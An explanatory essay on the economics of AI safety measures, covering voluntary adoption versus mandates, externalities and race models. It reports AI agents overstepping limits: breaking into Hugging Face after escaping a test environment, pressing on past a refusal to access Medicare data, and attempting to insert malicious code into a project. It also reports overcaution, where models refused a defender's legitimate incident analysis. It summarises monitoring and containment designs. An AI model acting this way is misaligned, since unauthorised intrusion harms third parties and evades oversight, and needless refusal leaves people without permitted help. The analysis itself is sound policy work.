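# AI safety measures: which ones developers adopt voluntarily and which need government mandates

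## Safety measures, their costs and the people they protect

AI safety measures are what developers do, or refrain from doing, to make harm from their AI models less likely or less severe. Companies take some of these measures voluntarily, because customers want them or because an accident would hurt the company. Other measures require money or time and mostly protect people who have never bought anything from the company. The dispute over government mandates is largely about these measures, and it centres on frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

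These companies sell access to their models. People pay a monthly fee for a chatbot, and businesses connect their own software to the model and pay according to how much they use it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, most of it from customers who pay according to use. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts first in its list of risks the company's warning to investors that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced models. A company in this business gains when its model becomes more useful and loses sales when anything keeps the model off the market.

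Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful. A language model that has only learned to predict the next word in a vast body of text will often respond to a question with more questions of the same kind. Developers therefore train it further, on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, until it does what the user asks. This makes the model worth paying for, and it also makes it safer, since a model that misreads its instructions can delete the wrong files. OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, as "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world" (Engadget, *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*), where "aligned" means that the model behaves as its developer and users intend. The slogan is fair evidence that OpenAI thinks alignment will sell, though it is poor evidence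 of how the model behaves. In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, the management scholars Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) had already suggested that companies competing to write the best coding assistant may produce more controllable models as a by-product, even if safety has no part in their motives.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had already paid to train the model, and an unreleased model brings in no sales. The delay mainly benefited people whose computers such a model might have entered without permission, and they do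 not pay OpenAI for that protection.

Some safety measures benefit both customers and strangers. Customers want a coding assistant to be persistent, because one that gives up at the first error is of little use, but the same persistence becomes a hazard when the obstacle is somebody else's password. Training that teaches a model where to stop therefore serves both groups. The developer faces a costly decision when that training has not worked well enough and the model is otherwise ready to sell, because it must choose whether to delay its release.

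### Twelve measures

Both kinds of measures begin long before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement from November 2026, describes three stages. During research, the company confines models to closed environments. During internal use, it tests and monitors them. At release, it guards against misuse by outsiders. The table covers these stages, along with measures that let outsiders learn what a developer is doing.

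| Measure | What the developer does | Main costs | Who gains protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and instruction-following training | Trains the model further so that it does what users ask and makes fewer mistakes | Money, computing power | Customers |
| Misuse refusals and monitoring | Trains the model to decline harmful requests and scans its use for abuse | Computing power, some lost sales | Possible victims of abuse; the developer's reputation |
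| Safeguards against biological and cyber misuse | Adds stricter filters and access limits where the model could help someone make a pathogen or break into computers | Lost sales, computing power | The general public; owners of computer systems |
| Protection of model weights from theft | Guards the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, against outside thieves and disloyal staff | Money, slower research | The developer; anyone a thief could harm with the copy |
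| Containment during training and testing | Runs models in closed environments ("sandboxes") from which they cannot reach outside systems | Money, delay | Owners of outside systems; the developer |
| Pre-release testing | Tests a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before making it available | Money, computing power, delay | Customers and the general public |
| External audit | Lets an outside body check whether its safety claims and procedures hold | Disclosure, staff time | Everyone who would otherwise have to take the developer's word |
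| Publication of safety frameworks and test results | Publishes its policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and what its tests found | Disclosure | The public, customers, regulators |
| Incident reporting | Tells victims, authorities or the public when a model has caused harm or nearly done so | Disclosure, lost sales | Victims; other developers' potential victims |
| Whistleblower protection | Refrains from punishing staff who report dangers | Disclosure at a time the developer does not choose | Staff; people exposed to the danger |
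| Sharing safety research | Gives its methods and findings to other developers and to academics | Disclosure of something rivals can use | People exposed to any developer's models |
| Slowing or pausing development | Delays or stops training or release | Delay, lost sales | The general public |

Several of the definitions come from the commitments that the US government obtained from AI companies in July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* sets out those commitments. It covers red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a model misbehave, as well as securing model weights, sharing information about dangerous capabilities, and publicly reporting what a model can and cannot do. It includes no protection for employees who speak out.

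### What the measures cost

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the figure varies considerably between kinds of work. The company expanded its monitoring after disclosing in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its available reasoning. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. The 20% overhead matters because computing is a major expense for frontier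 developers. It took 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

Containment mainly delays research. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" because engineers had to review the company's research workloads one at a time and decide which could safely resume. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models altogether from 20 September to 1 October, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported that in October the company also cut frontier models off from the internet during training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) mentions two milder ways to slow down, releasing a model to selected partners first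 and spacing releases further apart, and adds that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

Lost sales are harder to count because no company publishes the orders it turned away, but cyber safeguards show how they can happen. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the level of hacking ability that the company calls Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) defines this as the ability, with the right tools, to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The public version will review code for security and patch it, but Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* notes that it refuses to write a working demonstration of an attack. Honest security testers routinely write such demonstrations. A developer can win back some of that business by vetting users. Anthropic told investors that it runs "trusted access" programmes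 alongside its guardrails against cyber and biological misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

Developers that disclose information to outside assessors give up secrecy rather than money. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors that, depending on the task, let them see unfinished versions of models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Much of this is what a rival would most like to have. The parties tried to limit this exposure in the terms for one assessor, Apollo Research. Mowshowitz quotes those terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: six people work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.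 Allowing a developer to redact more protects more of its secrets but leaves outsiders able to check less.

Developers have no such control over whistleblowing, and staff run the risk themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed people with knowledge of the companies' internal debates. Some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Greg Casar, a member of Congress from Texas, responded that the public deserves "to hear directly from these employees".

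### Benefits that go to other people

Hugging Face was a third party to OpenAI's tests when it suffered the July break-in. A third party here is a person or organisation that is neither the developer nor its customer but that the developer's models can harm. Others have been in the same position. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. These included attempting to insert malicious code into an open-source project, which might then have spread to any software that used the project.

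The external benefit of a safety measure is the part of its benefit that goes to third parties and earns the developer nothing. Economists call such spillovers externalities. They can also be harmful, and the usual example is a factory that pollutes a river and passes part of its costs to people downstream. AI products can also harm third parties. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research on AI risks, gives the example of a system that people use to make fake intimate images. The victims bear the harm, which is not part of the cost of developing the product. The report adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, arrive late or are difficult to trace to their source. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the same problem in a discussion of tax policy, and its examples include privacy loss and the time users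 spend checking false outputs.

Most measures in the table have both private and external benefits. Weight security is an example. Under the 2023 commitments, companies were to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, which a business would want to guard anyway. But security also protects people who have no connection with the developer, since a thief could remove the refusals from a stolen copy and use it against them. A company may still adopt a measure with a large external benefit, because its own share of the benefit may cover the cost.

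Safety research is close to a public good, which one person can use without leaving less for others and which its producer cannot easily keep from those who did not pay. Once a developer publishes a better way to detect deception in a model, every rival can apply it, and the people whom those rivals' models might have harmed are safer too. The developer that paid for the research gets only a small part of that value, so each company has some reason to wait for another to do it. Bryan and Teodoridis suggest that universities may be better placed than companies to do this kind of safety work.

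A collective-action problem exists when every member of a group would be better off if all of them did something, yet each has a reason not to do it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the idea to accidents. One careless developer could bring down the whole industry, but that developer alone keeps the savings from carelessness, so developers are expected to take much less care than would be efficient. The argument depends on the public and lawmakers holding all developers responsible for what one of them did. There are signs that they might. In the week of Astra's release, two members of Congress introduced a bill to pause AI development, which Semafor called largely symbolic. Such a pause would apply to careful and careless companies alike. Slowing down raises the same collective-action problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's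 position as being that it will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow its pace only if the rest of the industry does.

Companies may also act on motives other than profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which legally requires it to balance stockholders' financial interests against "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct", according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The filing does not specify how much weight each side gets. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company may hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to a recent model whose initial training it had delayed to improve security.

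### From company policy to treaty

A promise like that one is a voluntary commitment, a public undertaking that no court or regulator can enforce as such. A mandate is a legal duty to take a measure, with penalties for developers that don't. The companies that made the 2023 commitments intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House text described the commitments as only a first step towards binding obligations. Seven companies signed at first and 15 in the end, by the count in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), frontier developers have invested more in safety than any law required, but they revise their commitments on their own and no outside body can require them to justify their decisions.

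AI safety measures can rest on anything from a company's private decision to an international treaty. A developer can write its own policy, such as a frontier safety framework, and change it at will. It can also make a public promise, alone or with other companies, as six developers did in the White House accord of 29 September 2026 on controls and audits. Governments can leave the choice of measures to developers but make carelessness more expensive through liability for harm, compulsory insurance or a tax. They can require developers to publish information, and the European Union's AI Act and several US state laws already impose duties on developers. A stricter law can prescribe particular safeguards, require approval before release or order a model off the market. A ban is stricter still, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops artificial superintelligence,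 according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. A national law binds only the developers within its jurisdiction, so governments would need an agreement with one another to bind developers abroad.

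## When a safety measure pays for itself

A developer that treats safety purely as a business decision compares what a measure earns with what it costs. Suppose that the measure lowers the probability of an accident by Δp and that the accident would cause harm worth D. On average the measure then prevents harm worth Δp·D. The developer itself bears only a share s of that harm, through compensation, lost business and its own repairs, so it saves s·Δp·D. It may also gain m in sales or trust. It pays C, the direct cost in money, staff time and computing power. It may also pay L, the lead cost, which is what a developer loses to rivals by taking a measure they do not take. The developer adopts the measure on its own if

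s·Δp·D + m ≥ C + L

Society gains from a safety measure when Δp·D is greater than C and loses when it is smaller, whether a company chooses the measure or a law requires it. The share s drops out because the total harm is the same whoever suffers it. The lead cost L mostly drops out too, because a sale that one developer loses usually goes to another. But L is not purely a transfer, because if customers move to a more careless developer, some of the danger moves with them.

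The rest of the prevented harm, (1 − s)·Δp·D, would have fallen on customers and third parties. Customers may pay the developer for their own protection, and m includes those payments. The external benefit is the harm prevented to third parties, who pay the developer nothing.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, an accident would cause $10 billion of harm, and a $50 million safety measure lowers its probability by one percentage point. The measure prevents $100 million of harm on average, twice what it costs. But the developer bears only 10% of the harm, so it saves $10 million on average. The measure pays for itself only if the developer's other benefits from adopting it cover the remaining $40 million.

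| Situation | Developer gains | Developer pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = $45m, L = 0 | $10m + $45m = $55m | $50m | Adopts the measure alone |
| m = $45m, L = $30m | $55m | $80m | Adopts it only if rivals do the same, which removes L |
| m = 0, L = 0 | $10m | $50m | Does not adopt it, even if rivals do |
| m = 0, L = 0, s raised to 50% | $50m | $50m | Just worth adopting |

This test divides measures into three classes. A measure is *adopted alone* when the developer's gains cover both the direct cost and the lead cost. It is *adopted by agreement* when the gains cover only the direct cost, so that each developer would take the measure if it could count on the others to do the same. It *needs outside compulsion* when society would benefit but the developer's gains do not cover even the direct cost. Courts can compel developers by making them pay for more of the harm, and legislatures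 can do so with a mandate. In the example, a mandate works if the developer expects breaking it to cost at least $40 million, which is the measure's $50 million cost minus the $10 million saving.

An agreement can also reduce m. Some of the $45 million may come from cautious customers who left less careful rivals, and the developer loses this advantage once those rivals become careful too. When L is zero, the developer has only $5 million to spare, so if the agreement cuts m below $40 million, no developer has a reason to keep the agreement.

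Nobody knows D or Δp precisely for a rare catastrophe, so the inequality is useful for sorting measures but not for setting a budget. The developer's own guess is also likely to be too low. Cristian Trout, who wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and works for a company that insures AI risks, expects overconfidence in a young industry with many venture-backed startups.

### What buyers can see

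Customers reward safety when they are the ones who would get hurt and can judge the risk. In the simplest economic models, buyers pay less for a dangerous product, and the lost revenue pushes the manufacturer towards the efficient level of care even without lawsuits. But Trout reviews later research finding that the less buyers can see of a product's safety, the further the manufacturer's precautions tend to fall below that level. A firm's reputation can partly make up for what buyers cannot see, though less well as competition increases.

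A business choosing an AI model can compare prices and speeds and check whether the code runs, but it is unlikely to see a rare failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model does something seriously wrong once in 100,000 tasks. A company that tries it on 1,000 tasks has about a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Even the developer may struggle to find such cases. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI took almost two months to notice that one of its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into an Australian government website, and that it found the case in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Customers have much less data to check. Since every developer can claim to be careful, customers have little reason to pay extra for the claim, and a developer that really was careful cannot recover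 the cost.

An outsider whom buyers trust can help them judge safety. American car insurers fund a research institute that publishes crashworthiness ratings, so buyers can compare cars without testing them. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, propose something similar for AI. Governments would license private organisations to verify that models meet set safety outcomes, and business and government buyers could make verification a condition of purchase. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes this scheme, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but the mechanism is sound within limits. Verification would raise m for developers that pass.

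Better information for buyers would do less for third parties, because even a buyer with perfect information pays mainly for their own protection. Trout mentions headlights that don't blind oncoming drivers among the improvements that insurers have more reason to promote than carmakers do. Car buyers have little reason to pay more for these headlights, since the benefit goes mainly to other drivers, but insurers pay for accidents involving drivers in either direction.

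### Damage larger than the company

If customers won't pay to protect third parties, the developer's remaining financial reason to protect them is the harm it would bear itself. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns. If a developer worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, it can cover at most 5% of the damage even if every victim sues and wins, so s cannot be higher than 5%. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Once the damage is large enough to bankrupt it, further damage costs its owners nothing, so they have no financial reason to prefer a $1 trillion accident to a $10 trillion one.

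Trout cites studies of environmental liability, including one of oil and gas drilling, that find strong evidence of this effect. He also discusses a complication raised by the economists Evans and Gilpatric. Bankruptcy takes away a company's future profits as well as its present assets, so owners who expect large profits have more to lose than the balance sheet shows. In their model, a company that mainly fears being ruined by an accident may take more care than is efficient. A company that mainly fears running out of money takes less care than its limited assets alone would predict, because spending on safety makes that more likely. A frontier developer could be in either position, and could move from one to the other after a bad year.

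The expectation of a government rescue lowers s further. A state can't credibly promise to abandon an important industry or the victims of a disaster, and a developer that knows this can leave taxpayers to cover part of the losses in the worst case.

The share s can be small because the damage is large, but it is also small when victims do not know who harmed them, when they decide that suing isn't worth it, or when no law covers what happened. The last three reasons all played a part in two incidents in 2026 in which the damage was modest.

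### Who paid for the 2026 incidents

Hugging Face did not at first know that OpenAI's agents were behind the July break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the digital keys its services use. The company found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. With staff working around the clock, it rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the keys, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement. It also advised its users to replace their own access tokens and check their accounts, so some of the clean-up fell to people who had no dealings with OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into four accounts across four publicly available services, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini,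 2026).

In the weeks that followed, OpenAI did not publicly agree to pay for any of this. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked it for $100 million worth of computing power and full records of what the models had done. OpenAI had publicly agreed to neither, Jacobs noted in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. The computing power was meant for researchers and developers building new cyber defences, so it would not have been compensation in the ordinary sense. By early August, Delangue spoke of good talks with OpenAI and ruled out going to court. He told CNN that his company had about 200 employees and neither the resources nor the wish for a long legal fight with the largest AI developers, according to the Russian-language report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). A legal right to compensation does little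 to raise s if the victim can't afford to use it.

On 29 September 2026, the public-interest group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, accusing it of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group asked for an injunction, a court order to stop OpenAI from doing such things again. An injunction would change OpenAI's future conduct but would not compensate Hugging Face for the July hack. OpenAI said the suit was without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

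On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved unpublished data. The data were aggregate figures with no personal information, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September, when it emailed an address for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, found the email the next day and spent several days confirming and repairing the weakness. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email, so the government caused part of the delay. The government then set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and Australian taxpayers bore the costs of the response.

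OpenAI is unlikely to be held responsible for what the agent did. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent broke no current Australian law, the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and the government did not expect the company to face consequences.

The incidents still cost OpenAI money. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day, or over $180 million a year at that rate, to search about 50 petabytes of records for similar cases, and that it had notified more than 100 organisations. OpenAI also apologised to Australians and sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to answer questions in Sydney. The prime minister described the Medicare breach itself as minor. A developer may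 well lose more than the victims do when a small incident becomes famous. But OpenAI spent the money examining its own records, and it was embarrassed because the incident became known. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email.

Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations spend more on protecting their websites. This was reasonable, because criminals run agents too, and he described the breach as "not super-sophisticated". Economists call an accident bilateral when both the injurer and the victim can make it less likely, and sometimes the victim can do so more cheaply. But following Kwon's advice would mean that third parties pay for precautions against other people's agents. An agent can try thousands of websites, and each owner would have to pay separately for protection that the developer could provide once.

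### Which measures pass

One objection is that safe AI is good AI, so companies will supply safety because they want to sell their products. Bryan and Teodoridis point to coding assistants as a case where competition may produce more controllable models. They add that more complex models may be easier to align and interpret. If so, a law limiting model size could block the research that would make them safe. The objection is strongest where failures hurt customers and happen often enough for customers to notice.

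Training models to be reliable and follow instructions pays for itself. A business that pays by usage can send less work next month to a coding assistant that keeps breaking things. Model prices don't show how much customers are paying for reliability, but a developer that neglected it would soon lose business. Developers therefore adopt this measure on their own, though other pressures may still affect how much they spend on it. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the share of OpenAI's computing power that goes to alignment had "substantially increased" to a low double-digit percentage. He was speaking three months after the Hugging Face breach, which suggests that customer demand was not the only reason for the increase.

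Refusing ordinary misuse also pays for itself, up to a point. A shop that puts a chatbot on its website does not want it to insult people or help with fraud, and victims can often trace such abuse to the developer. Refusals therefore protect the developer's reputation, as does monitoring for abuse. Beyond this level, each added filter uses computing power and turns away some honest requests, while the people it protects are increasingly those who have no dealings with the developer.

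Developers also protect their weights from theft largely out of self-interest, because a thief could run the model, or sell access to it, without having paid to train it. The developer bears a large share of that commercial loss but a much smaller share of any harm the thief might do to others. Even without a mandate, developers are therefore likely to adopt security good enough to stop a criminal or a dishonest employee. Security that would stop a foreign intelligence service costs more and slows research further, and much of the additional benefit goes to people outside the company. The commercial argument doesn't apply to developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can already download and run.

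Safety and sales begin to conflict when developers adopt stricter safeguards against biological and cyber misuse, as happened when Hugging Face was under attack. To trace what the intruder had done, its staff needed an AI model to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions, including real attack commands. They first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work", as Forlini reported, because the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers, which had the advantage of keeping the sensitive data in-house. Anthropic therefore lost a legitimate customer's work, and some of its lead, to a competitor whose model did not have the same restriction. The safeguard also delayed Hugging Face during an emergency, a harm that both society and the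 developer should count when weighing such measures. Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

An agreement among American developers would not have kept Hugging Face from turning to Z.ai. Even an agreement that every developer joined might not be enough. The damage from the worst biological or cyber accident could far exceed any company's worth, so the developer would bear only a small share of it (s is small), and the filters bring in little extra business. The strictest safeguards therefore probably need a government mandate, and developers will adopt only the looser ones voluntarily.

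Developers have a stronger commercial reason to run some pre-release tests than others. They have to test whether a model writes working code, because customers will notice if it doesn't. Testing whether the model could help someone make a pathogen finds dangers that ordinary customers will never encounter. Delaying a release for such tests can cost more than the tests themselves, largely because the developer loses ground to competitors. Most of that loss would disappear if all developers had to wait the same number of weeks, so longer testing is a good candidate for adoption by agreement.

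The view that safety measures pay for themselves is hardest to defend for containment during training and testing. Both 2026 incidents happened inside OpenAI, where there was no customer to complain, and involved models with fewer safeguards than the public versions. The agents were pursuing the tasks they had been given. The Medicare agent asked for data, was refused, and carried on. The agents at Hugging Face were looking for answers that would help them pass a test of hacking ability. This persistence looks like good performance if agents are judged only by whether they complete the task. A business would not want its own agent breaking into a government website, so some customers will pay for restraint after release, but nobody outside the company is in a position to ask for it during research.

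In 2025, Trout described a hypothetical catastrophe that would hurt third parties, in which a model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes. The incidents that later occurred were far milder. According to Infobae, OpenAI then added precautions to its training environments. Before the incidents, the share of the expected harm that OpenAI would bear itself had not been enough to produce containment that worked. Publicity has since raised that share, but a developer that has had no public incident feels less of this pressure. Minimum containment standards therefore need a government mandate, though any developer will provide some containment to keep its own systems running.

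Measures that inform outsiders have a particular drawback, because the information can help a developer's rivals and opponents. Releasing the complete records Delangue requested would help everyone who builds defences, but Jacobs points out that it would probably expose in detail how OpenAI's systems behave with their safeguards loosened. Competitors and lawyers could learn from that. OpenAI told the public in July that the models were running with reduced safety restrictions, and in September the plaintiffs in California included the decision to disable cyber guardrails in their case against the company.

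Publishing a safety framework takes little effort, and a company can word it carefully, so many developers will do it alone or once their rivals do. Publishing test results is more awkward because a frank developer can look worse than a vague one. That disadvantage shrinks if all developers publish results from the same tests in the same form, so this measure suits an agreement among them. An external audit takes more staff time and requires sharing more secrets, but it may pay for itself if large customers or insurers ask for one. Without such demand, developers will accept thorough audits only if their rivals must accept them too, and perhaps not even then.

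Of the disclosure measures, incident reporting benefits the developer least. A developer that keeps quiet about an incident nobody else has noticed faces no consequences, while one that reports it may face an inquiry, a lawsuit and a new law. Such reporting was still entirely voluntary when Australia decided to make it compulsory, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Companies do sometimes report against their narrow interest. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened and, after tightening its monitoring, told the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, though by then the whole country was watching. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. One reason may be that a company that reports alone attracts the blame for a problem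 its rivals may share, whereas a duty on everyone spreads the embarrassment. An agreement between developers would not be enough, because one could break it by saying nothing and nobody would know. Australia plans to combine the duty with some protection from penalties for companies that report in time, which makes reporting less risky for them.

Whistleblower protection helps managers a little, because staff who feel safe may warn them about problems early. Most of the benefit comes when an employee reveals a danger that the managers had decided to accept, and few companies will protect that kind of disclosure unless the law requires it.

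Sharing safety research does not pay for itself, because rivals get the results for free. Agreements among developers can help, since each one that contributes research also receives the others' results. But each developer would still rather keep research to itself if it makes a model more useful.

Slowing or pausing development depends on L more than any other measure does. A developer that pauses alone gives its customers time to try a competitor's model, and the dangerous work may continue elsewhere. Bryan and Teodoridis expect companies to race to market when they are rewarded for being first but don't bear the cost if the product proves dangerous. A short pause to fix an unready model may still make financial sense, since a bad release also loses customers. A developer can afford a long pause only if its rivals stop too, and even then each developer forgoes the revenue from its next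 model.

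## How competition between developers changes the choice

A developer that skips a safety measure saves its cost and may also win customers from a rival that adopts it. In one version of the invented example above, a measure costs a developer $50 million and brings it $55 million in savings and trust, but a developer that adopts it alone also loses $30 million in sales. If there are only two companies, A and B, those sales go to the other one. The table shows what each company gains or loses compared with neither adopting the measure.

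| | B takes the measure | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| A takes the measure | A +$5m, B +$5m | A −$25m, B +$30m |
| A skips it | A +$30m, B −$25m | A $0, B $0 |

Both companies would rather take the measure together than skip it together. But if B takes it, A makes $30 million by skipping it and only $5 million by taking it. If B skips it, A loses $25 million by taking it and nothing by skipping it. A therefore does better by skipping the measure whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both skip it and make nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone doesn't solve it, because each company would gain $25 million by breaking the promise while the other kept it. An agreement works only if breaking it costs a company at least that much.

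The choice changes if most of the customers who leave the careful company go to neither rival, so that the careless one gains only $2 million. B then prefers to take the measure if it expects A to take it, since $5 million is more than $2 million, and to skip it if it expects A to skip it. This is an assurance game, in which a promise that both companies believe is enough to get them both to take the measure.

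Much of the disagreement about AI races is about which of these games developers are playing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that those who favour racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, and it disputes that view. It argues that they may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If so, a developer that tries to speed up alone can expect to gain less than the table suggests, because its rival becomes more likely to speed up as well.

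### Cutting safety to finish first

The best-known formal model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), which long predates the current industry. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which reflects its talent and money and ranges from 0 to some maximum μ. Each team also chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

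A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 1 − e if another team does, where e, or enmity, measures how much worse it is to lose than to win. After a disaster, every team gets 0. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, points out that this last assumption makes a disaster equally bad for all the teams.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the most capable team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). The second team therefore does better by overtaking whenever s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e, so the leader cannot choose more safety than Δ/e without losing its place.

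With a gap of 0.2 and enmity (e) of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4, so the probability of disaster is 60%. If losing is as bad as a disaster (e = 1), this level falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 80%. If the teams care little about who wins (e = 0.2 or less), the leader can be perfectly safe.

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they tend to narrow the gap between the two leading teams. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and μ, that gap averages μ/3 with two teams and μ/6 with five. A small μ also makes the race more dangerous, because skill then matters little compared with willingness to take risks, and a weaker team can easily catch up by cutting safety.

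*Racing to the precipice* finds that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know where they stand, a result the paper calls surprising. Each cut in safety only slightly improves a team's chance of winning if it does not know its position, but a team that knows it is just behind also knows exactly how large a cut would put it in front. This is a reason not to publish developers' capabilities, but the result assumes that each team chooses its safety level once and never sees how the others respond.

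### The price of a month's delay

Gan (2026), in the November preprint *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the effect of competition. The paper models three developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power between research on more capable models, safety research and serving customers, with shares of 50%, 5% and 45% at full speed. The safety share is fixed at 5%, so each developer chooses only how much to put into capability research, and it chooses once for the whole period.

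The danger in the model is a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over an AI. It rises as AI systems become more capable and as developers improve them faster, and it falls as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been, so delay can help. The cumulative hazard H is the total danger over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A catastrophe at any one developer wipes out the future earnings of all three.

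If all goes well, one developer wins commercial leadership, which is worth half of the industry's total value, and the other half is divided equally. Arriving first makes a developer more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. A developer one year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other has a 55% chance of winning.

Now suppose that one of three level developers considers arriving a month later. The delay has two costs.

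- It receives its money a month later, which costs it r, or 0.25% of what it stands to receive.
- It loses ground to its rivals. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a month's delay lowers its chance of winning from 33.3% to about 31.7%. Given the size of the prize, that costs it another 2.5%.

The developer therefore loses 2.75% by taking the extra month, but the delay makes a catastrophe less likely. Let V be the amount by which cumulative hazard would fall if all three developers took a month longer. Each of them causes a third of the danger, so if only one waits, cumulative hazard falls by V/3. The developer accepts the delay if V/3 is at least 2.75%, which means V must be at least 8.25%.

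For any number of developers N, the condition is

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

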